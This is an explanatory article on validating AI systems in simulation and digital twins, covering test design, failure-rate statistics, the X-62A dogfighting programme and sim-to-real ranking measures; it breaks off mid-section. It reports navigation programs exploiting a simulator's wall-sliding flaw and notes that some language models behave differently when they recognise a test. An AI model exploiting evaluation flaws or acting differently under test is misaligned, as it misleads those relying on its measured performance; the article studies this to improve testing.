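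Real hardware can't run faster than real time, so this stage allows far fewer runs. But once the engineers have measured the 0.2-second delay, they can add it to the faster closed-loop test and run that test thousands of times. They usually send the simulated images to the computer by cable, which bypasses the lens and the heat sensor, so those parts remain simulated until the boat goes out on the water.

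### Choosing the test scenarios

A coverage grid is the simplest way to choose scenarios. The engineers pick a few values for each factor, such as distance, rain and wave height, and test every combination. This is easy to explain, but six factors with five values each already need 15,625 runs, and ten factors need almost 10 million. The grid can also miss faults that occur between the chosen values. For example, if it tests distances of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 metres, it will miss a fault that appears only between 110 and 140 metres.

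Space-filling designs spread a fixed number of runs over the whole range. In one common type, the Latin hypercube, a program with 500 runs divides the range of each factor into 500 slices and uses every slice exactly once, combining the factors at random. The runs then cover 500 different distances and 500 different strengths of rain. Since random combinations can leave large holes, the program may generate many such designs and keep the one whose points lie furthest apart. With ten factors, 500 points are still very sparse, and the runs can easily miss a failure that needs an unusual combination of four factors.

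A search for failures uses the results so far to decide what to test next. It might start with 500 runs whose settings are spread widely, then fit a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts the detection model's performance from the scenario settings. The search then runs the scenarios where the surrogate predicts failure or is most uncertain, updates the surrogate and repeats. A variant looks for boundaries, where a small change in the settings causes a large change in performance. For example, it might find that in heavy rain the detection rate drops from 95% at 120 metres to 20% at 150 metres. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends concentrating real trials at such boundaries.

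The failure rate in a search can't be used as an estimate of the failure rate in the field, because the search program keeps returning to situations where the model has already failed. Suppose the program runs 1,000 scenarios and the model fails in 300. Most of the 300 may be slight variations on a single situation, such as a kayak seen end-on in heavy rain. A longer search could raise the rate to 50% without any change in the model. How often the crew will miss a kayak depends on how often they meet one end-on in heavy rain, which the search doesn't take into account.

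Importance sampling lets the engineers concentrate on difficult scenarios and still estimate the field rate. They draw scenarios from a test distribution *q* that contains many difficult ones, and weight each failure by how common its scenario is in the real operating conditions, *p*:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the scenario in run *i*, and *F*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't. The weight is the same kind of ratio that corrects for too many kayaks in training data. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy rain at night, and the engineers use half of their 20,000 runs to test those conditions.

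| Conditions | Share of real encounters | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy rain at night | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 10,000 | 0 | 1.998 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 5%, but the weighted estimate is 2 in 20,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the engineers had drawn all 20,000 scenarios in their real proportions, only about 20 would have had heavy rain at night. They would have expected two failures among those 20, and could easily have seen none or five.

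The estimate is sensitive to scenarios the engineers undersample. A single failure in the second row would have had a weight of 1.998 and doubled the result. The engineers also need a good estimate of *p*, as they did when reweighting the training data. The test distribution must include every kind of scenario in which the model could fail, because weighting can't account for scenarios that are missing from it, such as those with electric surfboards.

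### Advantages over tests on the water

The clearest advantage of testing in the twin is that nobody gets hurt. The engineers can put a swimmer under the bow, or hide a kayak behind a ferry in fog, as often as they like. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that real flight data for air-combat AI are also scarce, expensive to collect and often classified.

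Engineers can also repeat a simulated run exactly, which they can't do with a trial at sea. If the model loses a dinghy 70 seconds into a run, they can replay those 70 seconds until they find the cause. But Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that machine-learning results are often hard to reproduce, partly because of random choices in the programs and differences between versions of software libraries. The engineers therefore have to save the random seed (the number that determines all the simulator's random choices) and the software versions with every run. Once they connect real hardware, small variations in its timing may still make two runs differ.

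The twin also records what was actually there (the ground truth), so the engineers can count every miss, including craft that nobody on a real patrol would have noticed.

Testers can run the old and new versions of a model through identical scenarios. *FALCON-S* (2026) compares five flight controllers using the same aircraft, sensor models and commands. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two controllers for a small drone face the same wind and sensor noise while the rudder flutters for about ten seconds, so differences in wind can't explain differences in how they perform. A standard neural network let the drone climb nearly 40 metres during the fault but steered it back to its path well afterwards. The other controller, whose settings a second network adjusts, held height and course better during the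 fault.

Testing both versions on identical scenarios also makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose the old detection model fails in 50 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one in 40. If the engineers had run each model on a different set of 1,000 scenarios, chance could easily explain the difference. If they run both on the same set, they can see that the new model fixed 12 failures and introduced two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The engineers can then examine the two new failures. The National Academies require this kind of check, called regression testing, whenever someone retrains a model under operational conditions.

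Speed and cost are harder to judge, because building the twin is expensive. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists high initial costs for models, computing and staff, and testers may also have to buy the rights to use the system's software. After that, each extra run costs little more than the computing time. The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement.

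### Thirty thousand runs without a failure

Low failure rates take a very large number of trials to demonstrate. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need enough trials that a model with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

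$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. This number is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate. A single failure raises it to about 47,400. If the engineers retrain the model to fix that failure, they have a new model and must start counting again with fresh scenarios.

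By the same shortcut, the ten thousand ordinary runs without a failure in the importance-sampling example show only that the failure rate in ordinary conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. The true rate for all conditions could therefore be about four times the estimate of 1 in 10,000.

A crew that staged ten encounters on the water every evening would need 3,000 evenings, or more than eight years, to complete 30,000. If each encounter lasts two minutes and the twin runs in real time, 100 computers can simulate them all in ten hours. Even if the twin took 15 times as long as reality, as the mobile-network twin *OpenTwin* does, the computers would need about six days.

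The runs must be independent, and their scenarios must reflect real operating conditions. Thirty thousand frames from one encounter count as one trial, and 100 slight variations on each of 300 scenarios provide far less evidence than 30,000 separate scenarios.

Even if the model passes every run, the resulting bound on its failure rate applies only to the simulated world. Suppose spray covers the lens in one real encounter in 1,000, the model always fails when it does, and the twin has no spray. The model could pass all 30,000 runs and still fail in the harbour at least ten times as often as the bound allows. Three million runs would tighten the bound a hundredfold without revealing the problem. The model may also have learned to exploit flaws in the simulator that trained it, so that its results in that simulator overstate its real performance.

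### The X-62A programme

American researchers have taken AI for a fighter jet through the whole cycle of simulation, flight and retraining. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution programme to develop AI that could dogfight, or fight other aircraft at close range. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the early steps. In August 2020, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

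The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, which included agents from its own programme for combat beyond visual range. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the dogfighting programme's official total as 21 test flights and over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* adds that the flights took place in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, and that engineers reprogrammed the agents nearly every day. Neither account states how many of the changed lines belonged to the agents or how often the agents were retrained.

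Shield AI, a company that developed some of the agents, describes its tests in *Autonomy for the World*. After training on millions of simulated dogfights a day, its agents went through digital tests, tests with real aircraft hardware and supervised flights. Before flying, an agent was expected to win more than 90% of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. It also had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, with almost no violations.

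Such thresholds are far less strict than a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They were acceptable because the flights didn't rely on the agents for safety. The aircraft had automatic "safety trips" to keep it within set limits, and the pilots could disengage the AI independently. Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said at the time that there was no civil or military way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. This separate protection also let the Air Force Research Laboratory's team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

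DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues on the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without saying what they were. Shield AI gives an example from early flights, when pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to the distance from the other aircraft, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights, but gives no figures.

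Shield AI presents this as evidence that simulation and flight don't match exactly, but the account doesn't show that the real jet flew differently from the simulated one. The agent may have closed in just as fast in the simulator, where the approach still scored well and no pilot was sitting in the aircraft. If so, the fault lay in the training objective. A more accurate flight model would not have revealed that fault, but pilots watching the simulated fights might have noticed it.

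In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and according to Kohler the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Official accounts don't give the number of wins. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements. Showing a loss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 engagements without a loss, by the shortcut above, so his figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

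In Have Remy, a later project on the same aircraft, Test Pilot School students and the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomized settings. The best agents moved up to more detailed simulators. In the last of these, students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew on about six flights in autumn 2025.

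The agents mostly behaved as expected, but the pilots sometimes didn't recognise their technique. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. It may or may not have behaved differently in simulation, since an agent can learn a strange manoeuvre in a simulator and repeat it in the air. Engineers could find out by rerunning the same scenario in simulation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that engineers could recreate the flight behaviour in simulation and test updates within hours. It also reports over 100 test points in the air and describes the transfer from simulation as robust, but doesn't publish a measure of how closely the flights matched the simulation.

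Those flights tested the agents on a real aircraft against simulated missiles. In the December 2022 flights, the opponents and weapons were also simulated. The programme has gradually replaced the simulated parts with real ones, first the aircraft and then the opponent. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, so these tests no longer depend on a single special aircraft.

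Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) reported that the X-62A had used a real infrared sensor, instead of simulated target data, to intercept a T-38 jet. The AI carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if all 27 succeeded, its failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

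## How simulated and real results differ, and how the difference is measured

Suppose the patrol boat's retrained model finds 95% of kayaks in the twin but only 80% in the harbour. Engineers call this difference between a model's behaviour in simulation and in real conditions the sim-to-real gap. They need to know what causes it, because more accurate images won't help if the problem is that the simulated kayakers steer unrealistically.

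### Sources of the gap

Many of the causes look minor. Liu and David write that simulators often ignore friction, air resistance, changing light, noise and sensor delays. Even an object's colour can change a test result. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested Octo-Base, a robot policy trained on recordings of real robots. Its success rate was 0% when the simulated robot arm had its original colours, and 29.3% with one set of colours that they had matched to video of the real arm.

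Simulated sensors are often more accurate than real ones. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) worked with a small wheeled robot that had to stop within 20 centimetres of a goal. The simulator always gave the robot its exact position. On the real robot, position estimates from the wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres on average, so even a program that navigated perfectly in simulation would often have stopped in the wrong place. The team had to add a lidar sensor, which cut the error to about 7 centimetres.

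Errors in movement and contact can make a simulated test too hard or too easy. Li and colleagues recorded a real arm picking up a drinks can and replayed its movements in simulation. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm strayed from the path and missed the can, and it succeeded only after they tuned the settings. The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) attaches an object to a gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, to stop objects from slowly slipping out. As a result, a simulated cup stays in a weak grip that a real cup could slip from.

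Timing can differ even between two simulators. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) connected a pedestrian-warning system for cars to two driving simulators. One exchanged data with the warning system synchronously. The other sent a message every 40 milliseconds, and the warning system missed about one in five. At 90 km/h, a car travels another metre for each missed message before the system gets new data. Borg and colleagues repeated every scenario 20 times and found that the missed messages didn't affect their results. A system that has to react within a few hundredths of a second might still fail because of missed messages alone.

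Simulated people may behave too predictably. For example, a simulated kayaker may paddle straight on when a real one would turn away from the patrol boat. Opponents are even harder to simulate because they adapt. A smuggler who discovers that the camera loses boats in front of a sun-warmed quay wall will follow the wall every night, while simulated boats go there only by chance.

Finally, a twin can simulate every situation accurately but still misrepresent how often each one occurs. Suppose version A of the detection model finds 90% of craft in dry weather and 50% in rain, while version B finds 80% and 75%. If 5% of encounters happen in rain, A finds 88% of all craft and B finds 80%. If 40% happen in rain, A finds 74% and B finds 78%. An error in the twin's share of rainy encounters can therefore lead the port authority to pick the worse version.

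Real robots show the same effect. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot policies on nine real tasks. GR00T N1.7 did best when the researchers changed the lighting or blurred the images, while π0.5 did best when they moved the objects, reworded the instructions or swapped in unfamiliar objects. A test made up mostly of lighting changes would favour GR00T N1.7, the wrong policy for a kitchen where people often move things.

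### Looks, responses and scores

Engineers need separate tests to find out whether simulated images look real, whether the model responds to them as it does to real ones, and whether simulated scores predict real scores. They can judge appearance by eye or with a program that measures image quality. To compare responses, they might recreate 200 recorded harbour scenes in the twin and check whether the model marks the same craft in each real image and its copy. To compare scores, they need paired trials, in which they run the same scenario in the twin and in reality. Some language models complicate these comparisons because they can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

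Simulated images that look real to people can still change a model's behaviour. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 3D copies of real scenes from short videos and tested robot policies in them. At first, the simulated scores predicted the real ones poorly. The researchers suspected that small differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects were the cause. To check, they ran policies on a real robot, with real movement and contact, but gave them only simulated images. The results suggested that the images were the main source of error.

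A simulator can also give a model the wrong score when the model acts just as it would in reality. In Nishizawa and colleagues' simulator, a policy might receive perfect images and send the same commands it would send to the real robot. But if its grip is too weak, the real cup falls while the simulated cup stays in the gripper. Better images wouldn't reveal this error, because it is in the simulator's contact rule.

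Realistic looks are therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, and studies of world models support this. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people grade generated videos of robots at work from 0 to 3. In effect, a video earned two points if the task ended as it had with the real robot, and one point if the images were stable and plausible. They then compared the grades with automatic measures of video quality. Two measures of picture steadiness correlated negatively with the grades (−0.45 and −0.42). A world model can do well on such measures by producing a frozen picture that does not respond to the robot's actions.

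A group of visual-fidelity measures did much better, with an average correlation of 0.78. But part of this agreement comes from the scoring method, because visual quality was worth one of the three points.

Other comparisons show that video can look good without being useful. *World-in-World* (2025) reports that visual quality didn't guarantee task success, and that how well the world model followed commands mattered more. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored best on appearance but improved little on the robot-specific measures.

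Conversely, a test can be useful without looking very realistic. Jain and colleagues removed the surface textures from some of their scenes. After a little extra training on simulated images, the policies' scores in these plain scenes still matched their real scores fairly well, though scores in the realistic scenes matched more closely. Few researchers make this comparison for world models; *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts only about a dozen works that check whether a world model ranks policies correctly.

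### Correlation and ranking errors

Suppose the port authority tests four versions of the detection model, each in the harbour and in two different twins. The table shows the percentage of craft that each version finds, using invented figures.

| | Harbour | Twin 1 | Twin 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 40 | 60 | 46 |
| Version B | 50 | 70 | 44 |
| Version C | 60 | 80 | 66 |
| Version D | 70 | 90 | 64 |
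| Average error | | 20 | 6 |
| Correlation *r* | | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.10 |

Twin 1 ranks the versions correctly, but every score is 20 points too high. Twin 2's scores are much closer to the real ones, but it wrongly ranks A above B and C above D. If the authority uses Twin 1 and picks the version with the highest simulated score, it will choose D, the best one, but will expect D to find 90% of craft when it really finds 70%. If it uses Twin 2, it will choose C, whose real score is close to its simulated score but 10 points below D's real score.

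The correlation in the table is Pearson's *r*. If *R*<sub>i</sub> is the real score of version *i*, *S*<sub>i</sub> is its simulated score, and a bar marks an average over all versions, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the pairs of simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means a higher simulated score is little help in predicting the real one. Adding 20 points to every simulated score leaves *r* unchanged, because the formula uses only each score's difference from the average of its set.

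Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses of *r*. It can fall even when a simulator ranks every version correctly, if the scores lie on a curve instead of a line. And when all the versions are about equally good, chance errors in the real trials can change it a lot. A common alternative, Spearman's ρ, applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores, so a curve doesn't lower it. But swapping two versions half a point apart lowers ρ as much as swapping two versions 30 points apart.

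They therefore proposed a measure that takes the size of the mistake into account, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For two versions *i* and *j*, the violation is

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and for *N* versions

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{j}\; V_{ij}$$

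For each version, the formula takes the worst ranking mistake involving that version, measured by the gap between the two versions' real results. It then averages these gaps over all versions. In Twin 2, each version has swapped places with another whose real result is 10 points better or worse, so the average is 10 points, or 0.10. A perfect ranking scores 0.

These measures are uncertain when the engineers have only a few versions to compare. With five versions and an observed *r* of 0.9, the usual 95% range for the true correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. Including a very bad version also tends to raise *r* without showing that the simulator can separate the good ones, because almost any simulator can distinguish a barely trained model from a finished one.

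### Robots that slid along walls

Simulators and robots have improved a great deal since Kadian and colleagues ran their experiment, but it remains an unusually clear case of an AI exploiting a simulator's mistake. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each layout, and copied it into Habitat, a simulator that a public navigation contest had used in 2019. They then tested nine navigation programs, all trained in simulation, running each 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the copy. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

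With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every program reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For a second score, which rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulation ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order.

Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, which is common in video games because it makes steering smoother for human players. The real robot's bumper stopped it whenever it touched something. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through a wall. Programs could therefore press against walls and get credit for routes shorter than any real robot could take.

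The team turned sliding off, tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the settings that gave the highest correlation between simulated and real results. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, while the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. The team did not retrain any of the nine programs.

Two of the programs show what the change did. One had trained with sliding switched on and the other with sliding off.

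| Route score, from 0 to 1 | Trained with sliding | Trained without sliding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator with sliding | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Simulator without sliding | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Real room | 0.58 | 0.74 |

With sliding on, the two looked equally good in simulation. With sliding off, the simulator showed a clear difference between them and ranked them correctly, though it now underestimated both.

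The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat higher than it would be for new programs, because the team chose from 22 combinations of settings using the same nine programs and room that gave the final figure. The best combination had no random error in the robot's movements, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues think their model of those errors may have been wrong.

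### Errors that training and testing share

When developers train and test a program in the same simulator, the simulator's mistakes affect both training and testing. If the simulator wrongly lets a robot slide along walls, a program that learned to slide in training will also slide in the test and score well. Even testing in new rooms doesn't reveal the problem, because the robot can slide along those walls too.

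The patrol boat could have a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose the twin's graphics software leaves a faint bright edge, one pixel wide, around every craft. During retraining, the detection model learns to detect craft by that edge because it is a more reliable cue than a kayak's heat pattern. The model then finds nearly every craft in the twin's scenes, even in rain, fog or darkness. The real camera records no such edge, so the model misses most of the kayaks.

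Engineers can look for such errors by testing the model in a second simulator that other people built with different software. If that simulator doesn't draw the edge, the detection rate will drop sharply. Engineers can't tell from the drop which simulator is right, but they'll know to investigate before anyone relies on the model at sea.

Borg and colleagues measured how much results can differ between two simulators. Their 2020 experiment used PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, commercial simulators of that time, so its exact figures are also out of date. They kept the scene simple, with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. A search program varied the speeds, the pedestrian's starting position and the walking direction to find dangerous scenarios and produced 400 in each simulator. The researchers counted a safety violation if the warning system failed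 to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

The search found similar numbers of violations in the two simulators, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when the team ran each scenario in the other simulator, only 78 of PreScan's violations (34%) occurred again in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and in 45 the warning system now detected the pedestrian. The system had handled 38 other scenarios correctly in PreScan, but these became violations in Pro-SiVIC. In the opposite direction, 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 violations (90%) occurred again in PreScan.

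Some of this disagreement comes from the search, which looks for scenarios that are extreme in one simulator and so are likely to be less extreme in another. The simulators also moved cars and pedestrians differently. The only finding that held in both was that the warning system failed in every scenario where the car was going 72 km/h or more. That is stronger evidence of a real weakness than a failure in one simulator, though the team didn't test a real car. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators.

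*Two is Better Than One* (2023), another early study, tested a lane-keeping program in two general-purpose simulators and combined the results, giving priority to failures that occurred in both. The combined results predicted the program's failures in a digital twin better than either simulator did alone, but the twin was itself a simulation. Before deciding whether to field a system, engineers should also investigate failures that occur in only one simulator, because that simulator may be the accurate one. For example, if the detection model misses kayaks seen end-on in only one simulator, that scenario is a good candidate for a trial on the water.

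Two simulators can also share a mistake. Kadian and colleagues found that robots slid along walls by default in at least two other simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab. A team that had chosen one of these as its second simulator could have seen the same high scores. The second simulator should therefore work differently from the first. For the patrol boat, it could use a different graphics engine and independently measured material properties.

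### Robot arms, from SIMPLER to reconstructed scenes

Li and colleagues released SIMPLER, an influential simulator, in 2024. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated robot, copied the textures of real objects, and tuned the arm's controller to follow recorded movements, but didn't try to copy every detail of the real setting. For six policies on one type of robot, simulated and real success had an average correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. An open-loop test, which ranked the policies by how closely their movements matched recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. One of the six policies came from the very beginning of its training, which probably made a high correlation easier to reach.

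They also used the simulator to predict how changing the real arm's appearance would affect two policies. In simulation, Octo-Base had been very sensitive to the arm's colour, while RT-1-X had not. The researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper of several designs and found the same difference. De Domenico and colleagues require a twin to make risky predictions of this kind.

SIMPLER's high correlation with real results hasn't held for newer policies. *AutoEval* (2025) describes one, Open-π0, that did very badly at putting an eggplant into a sink in simulation but usually succeeded in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gives SIMPLER an average correlation of only 0.40 for five newer policies, compared with 0.785 for another simulator, REALM. The robot and many of the tasks were different too, so the new policies aren't the only possible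 reason for the drop. The researchers also made only five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and disturbance. Still, a team can't assume that a correlation measured on one set of policies will hold for the next.

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly reconstructed real scenes from video. In *PolaRiS*, Jain and colleagues film a room for a few minutes, turn the video into a 3D scene by Gaussian splatting, and add movable objects and a physics simulator. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. They ran each policy 20 times in each of six real scenes and 50 times in each simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81.

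These figures depend on extra training. Jain and colleagues briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes to accustom it to simulated images. The correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately without this training, but it fell again with too much, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated examples.

Nearly all of the same policies scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a widely used simulated benchmark, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to very good. As in the navigation contest, the test was too easy to show the differences between them.

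Two later projects support the general approach. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real tests and reports a correlation of 0.96. Its evidence for opening and closing things is weaker because there were fewer real tests. Nishizawa and colleagues compared two policies at a time, on three tasks in three reconstructed scenes, and the simulator ranked the better policy higher in eight of the nine comparisons. Guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time, but with only nine comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. They also tried to use image-quality scores to predict which reconstructions would rank policies correctly, but found no reliable rule.

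Most of this work involves rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends the method to soft objects, whose changing shapes are harder to simulate.

### Robot tests in learned world models

A world model can replace the physics simulator as well as the graphics, so the policy responds only to images that the world model generates. An early version in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) ranked the policies in the same order as real tests but had trouble showing realistic contact with objects. Ctrl-World, a world model that Jain and colleagues tested, also had trouble with contact and often generated objects that behaved impossibly. Its MMRV was 0.22, so it misranked policies whose real performance differed widely.

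Google DeepMind researchers got better results with the video model Veo 2, which they had trained further on robot data. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt the best policy's performance most, followed by a new background, and real tests confirmed this order.

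Each of those simulated attempts lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether it had succeeded. In one generated video, an object appeared out of nowhere while the robot was handling something else. Longer attempts are harder to simulate because the world model bases each new image on its earlier ones, so small mistakes accumulate.

By 2026, world models could agree closely with real tests. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) used a second AI model to judge the generated videos and reported a correlation of 0.989 with real results. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 for Ctrl-World. A correlation calculated across tasks partly reflects differences in their difficulty. If the same tasks are easy or hard in both the world model and reality, the correlation will be high even if the world model doesn't predict which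 policy is better at a given task.

The absolute scores in *ProWorld* are less accurate than its correlation suggests. The line that best fits its results is

$$\text{simulated success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.53$$

in percentage points. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19% in the world model, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the weak policy would have scored about 26%.

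These high correlations may not carry over to the patrol boat. The robot policies in these tests had learned mostly from real robots, so they had little chance to learn a simulator's mistakes. The boat's detection model will have trained on a hundred thousand images from the same twin that tests it, which makes it more like the navigation programs that slid along walls. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw. When the engineers measure how well the twin ranks versions, they should therefore include models retrained in it.

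### When a correct ranking is enough

Li and colleagues want the better policy in simulation to be the better one in reality, so that developers know which changes to keep. They say they don't aim to reproduce real success rates. Even if the simulated scores are wrong, a correct ranking is enough when the decision is a choice between versions. The patrol boat's engineers might train 20 versions, test them all in the twin, and take only the best two out on the water. They would still choose the right two if every score were 20 points too high.

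Finding faults doesn't require accurate percentages either. In one scene generated by Choromanski and colleagues' world model, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a nearby red block. The researchers then reproduced this behaviour with a real robot and props. They knew from the world model what to look for, and didn't need to know how often it would happen.

A correct ranking isn't enough if the system has to reach a set level of performance. Suppose the port authority requires the model to find 85% of craft. Version D passes in Twin 1 with 90%, but finds only 70% in the harbour. All four versions are too poor to field, even though the twin ranks them correctly. The same problem arises when the model is compared with an alternative that has no simulated score. If a human lookout finds 75% of craft on real patrols, D's score in the twin makes it look 15 points better than the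 lookout, when it is actually 5 points worse.

To correct a biased score, engineers need real trials of the version they want to field, in conditions like those it will meet. The authority can't subtract 20 points from every score, because it knows the size of the error only from real trials, and the error may be different for the next version or in other weather. *ProWorld* scores weak policies too high and strong ones too low, while SIMPLER was badly wrong about one policy on one task.

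Even when the twin is used only to rank versions, the crew needs to know how large a lead is reliable. If earlier paired trials show that the twin sometimes reverses the order of two versions whose real scores differ by 10 points, a three-point lead in the twin is no reason to prefer one version, and the crew should try both on the water.

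## Combining simulated runs with a few real trials

The port authority wants to know how often the retrained detection model will find a craft in the harbour. A hundred real encounters would give an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error, while ten thousand simulated ones would give a precise estimate that may be biased. Engineers can average the results of many runs in the twin, then correct that average using paired trials, which show how far the twin differs from reality.

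### The combined estimate

Score each encounter 1 if the model marks the craft in time for the boat to avoid it, and 0 otherwise. In paired trial *i*, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the result on the water and *S*<sub>i</sub> is the result of the same encounter in the twin. There are *n* such pairs. The twin also runs *N* further encounters, whose results carry a tilde. The combined estimate of the real success rate is

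$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{S}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_i - S_i\big)$$

This is the correction from prediction-powered training, applied to a success rate instead of a training loss. The twin's own success rate again cancels out on average, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the twin is.

The twin can show whether the real trials happened to be easy or hard. Suppose the model succeeds in 80 of 100 real encounters, 81 of their simulated copies, and 78% of 10,000 further simulated runs. The 100 encounters were probably a little easier than usual, since the model did better on their copies than in the further runs. The simulated copies also overstated real success by one percentage point, so the combined estimate is 78 − 1 = 77%, not 80%.

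The further runs and the paired trials are independent, so their variances add up:

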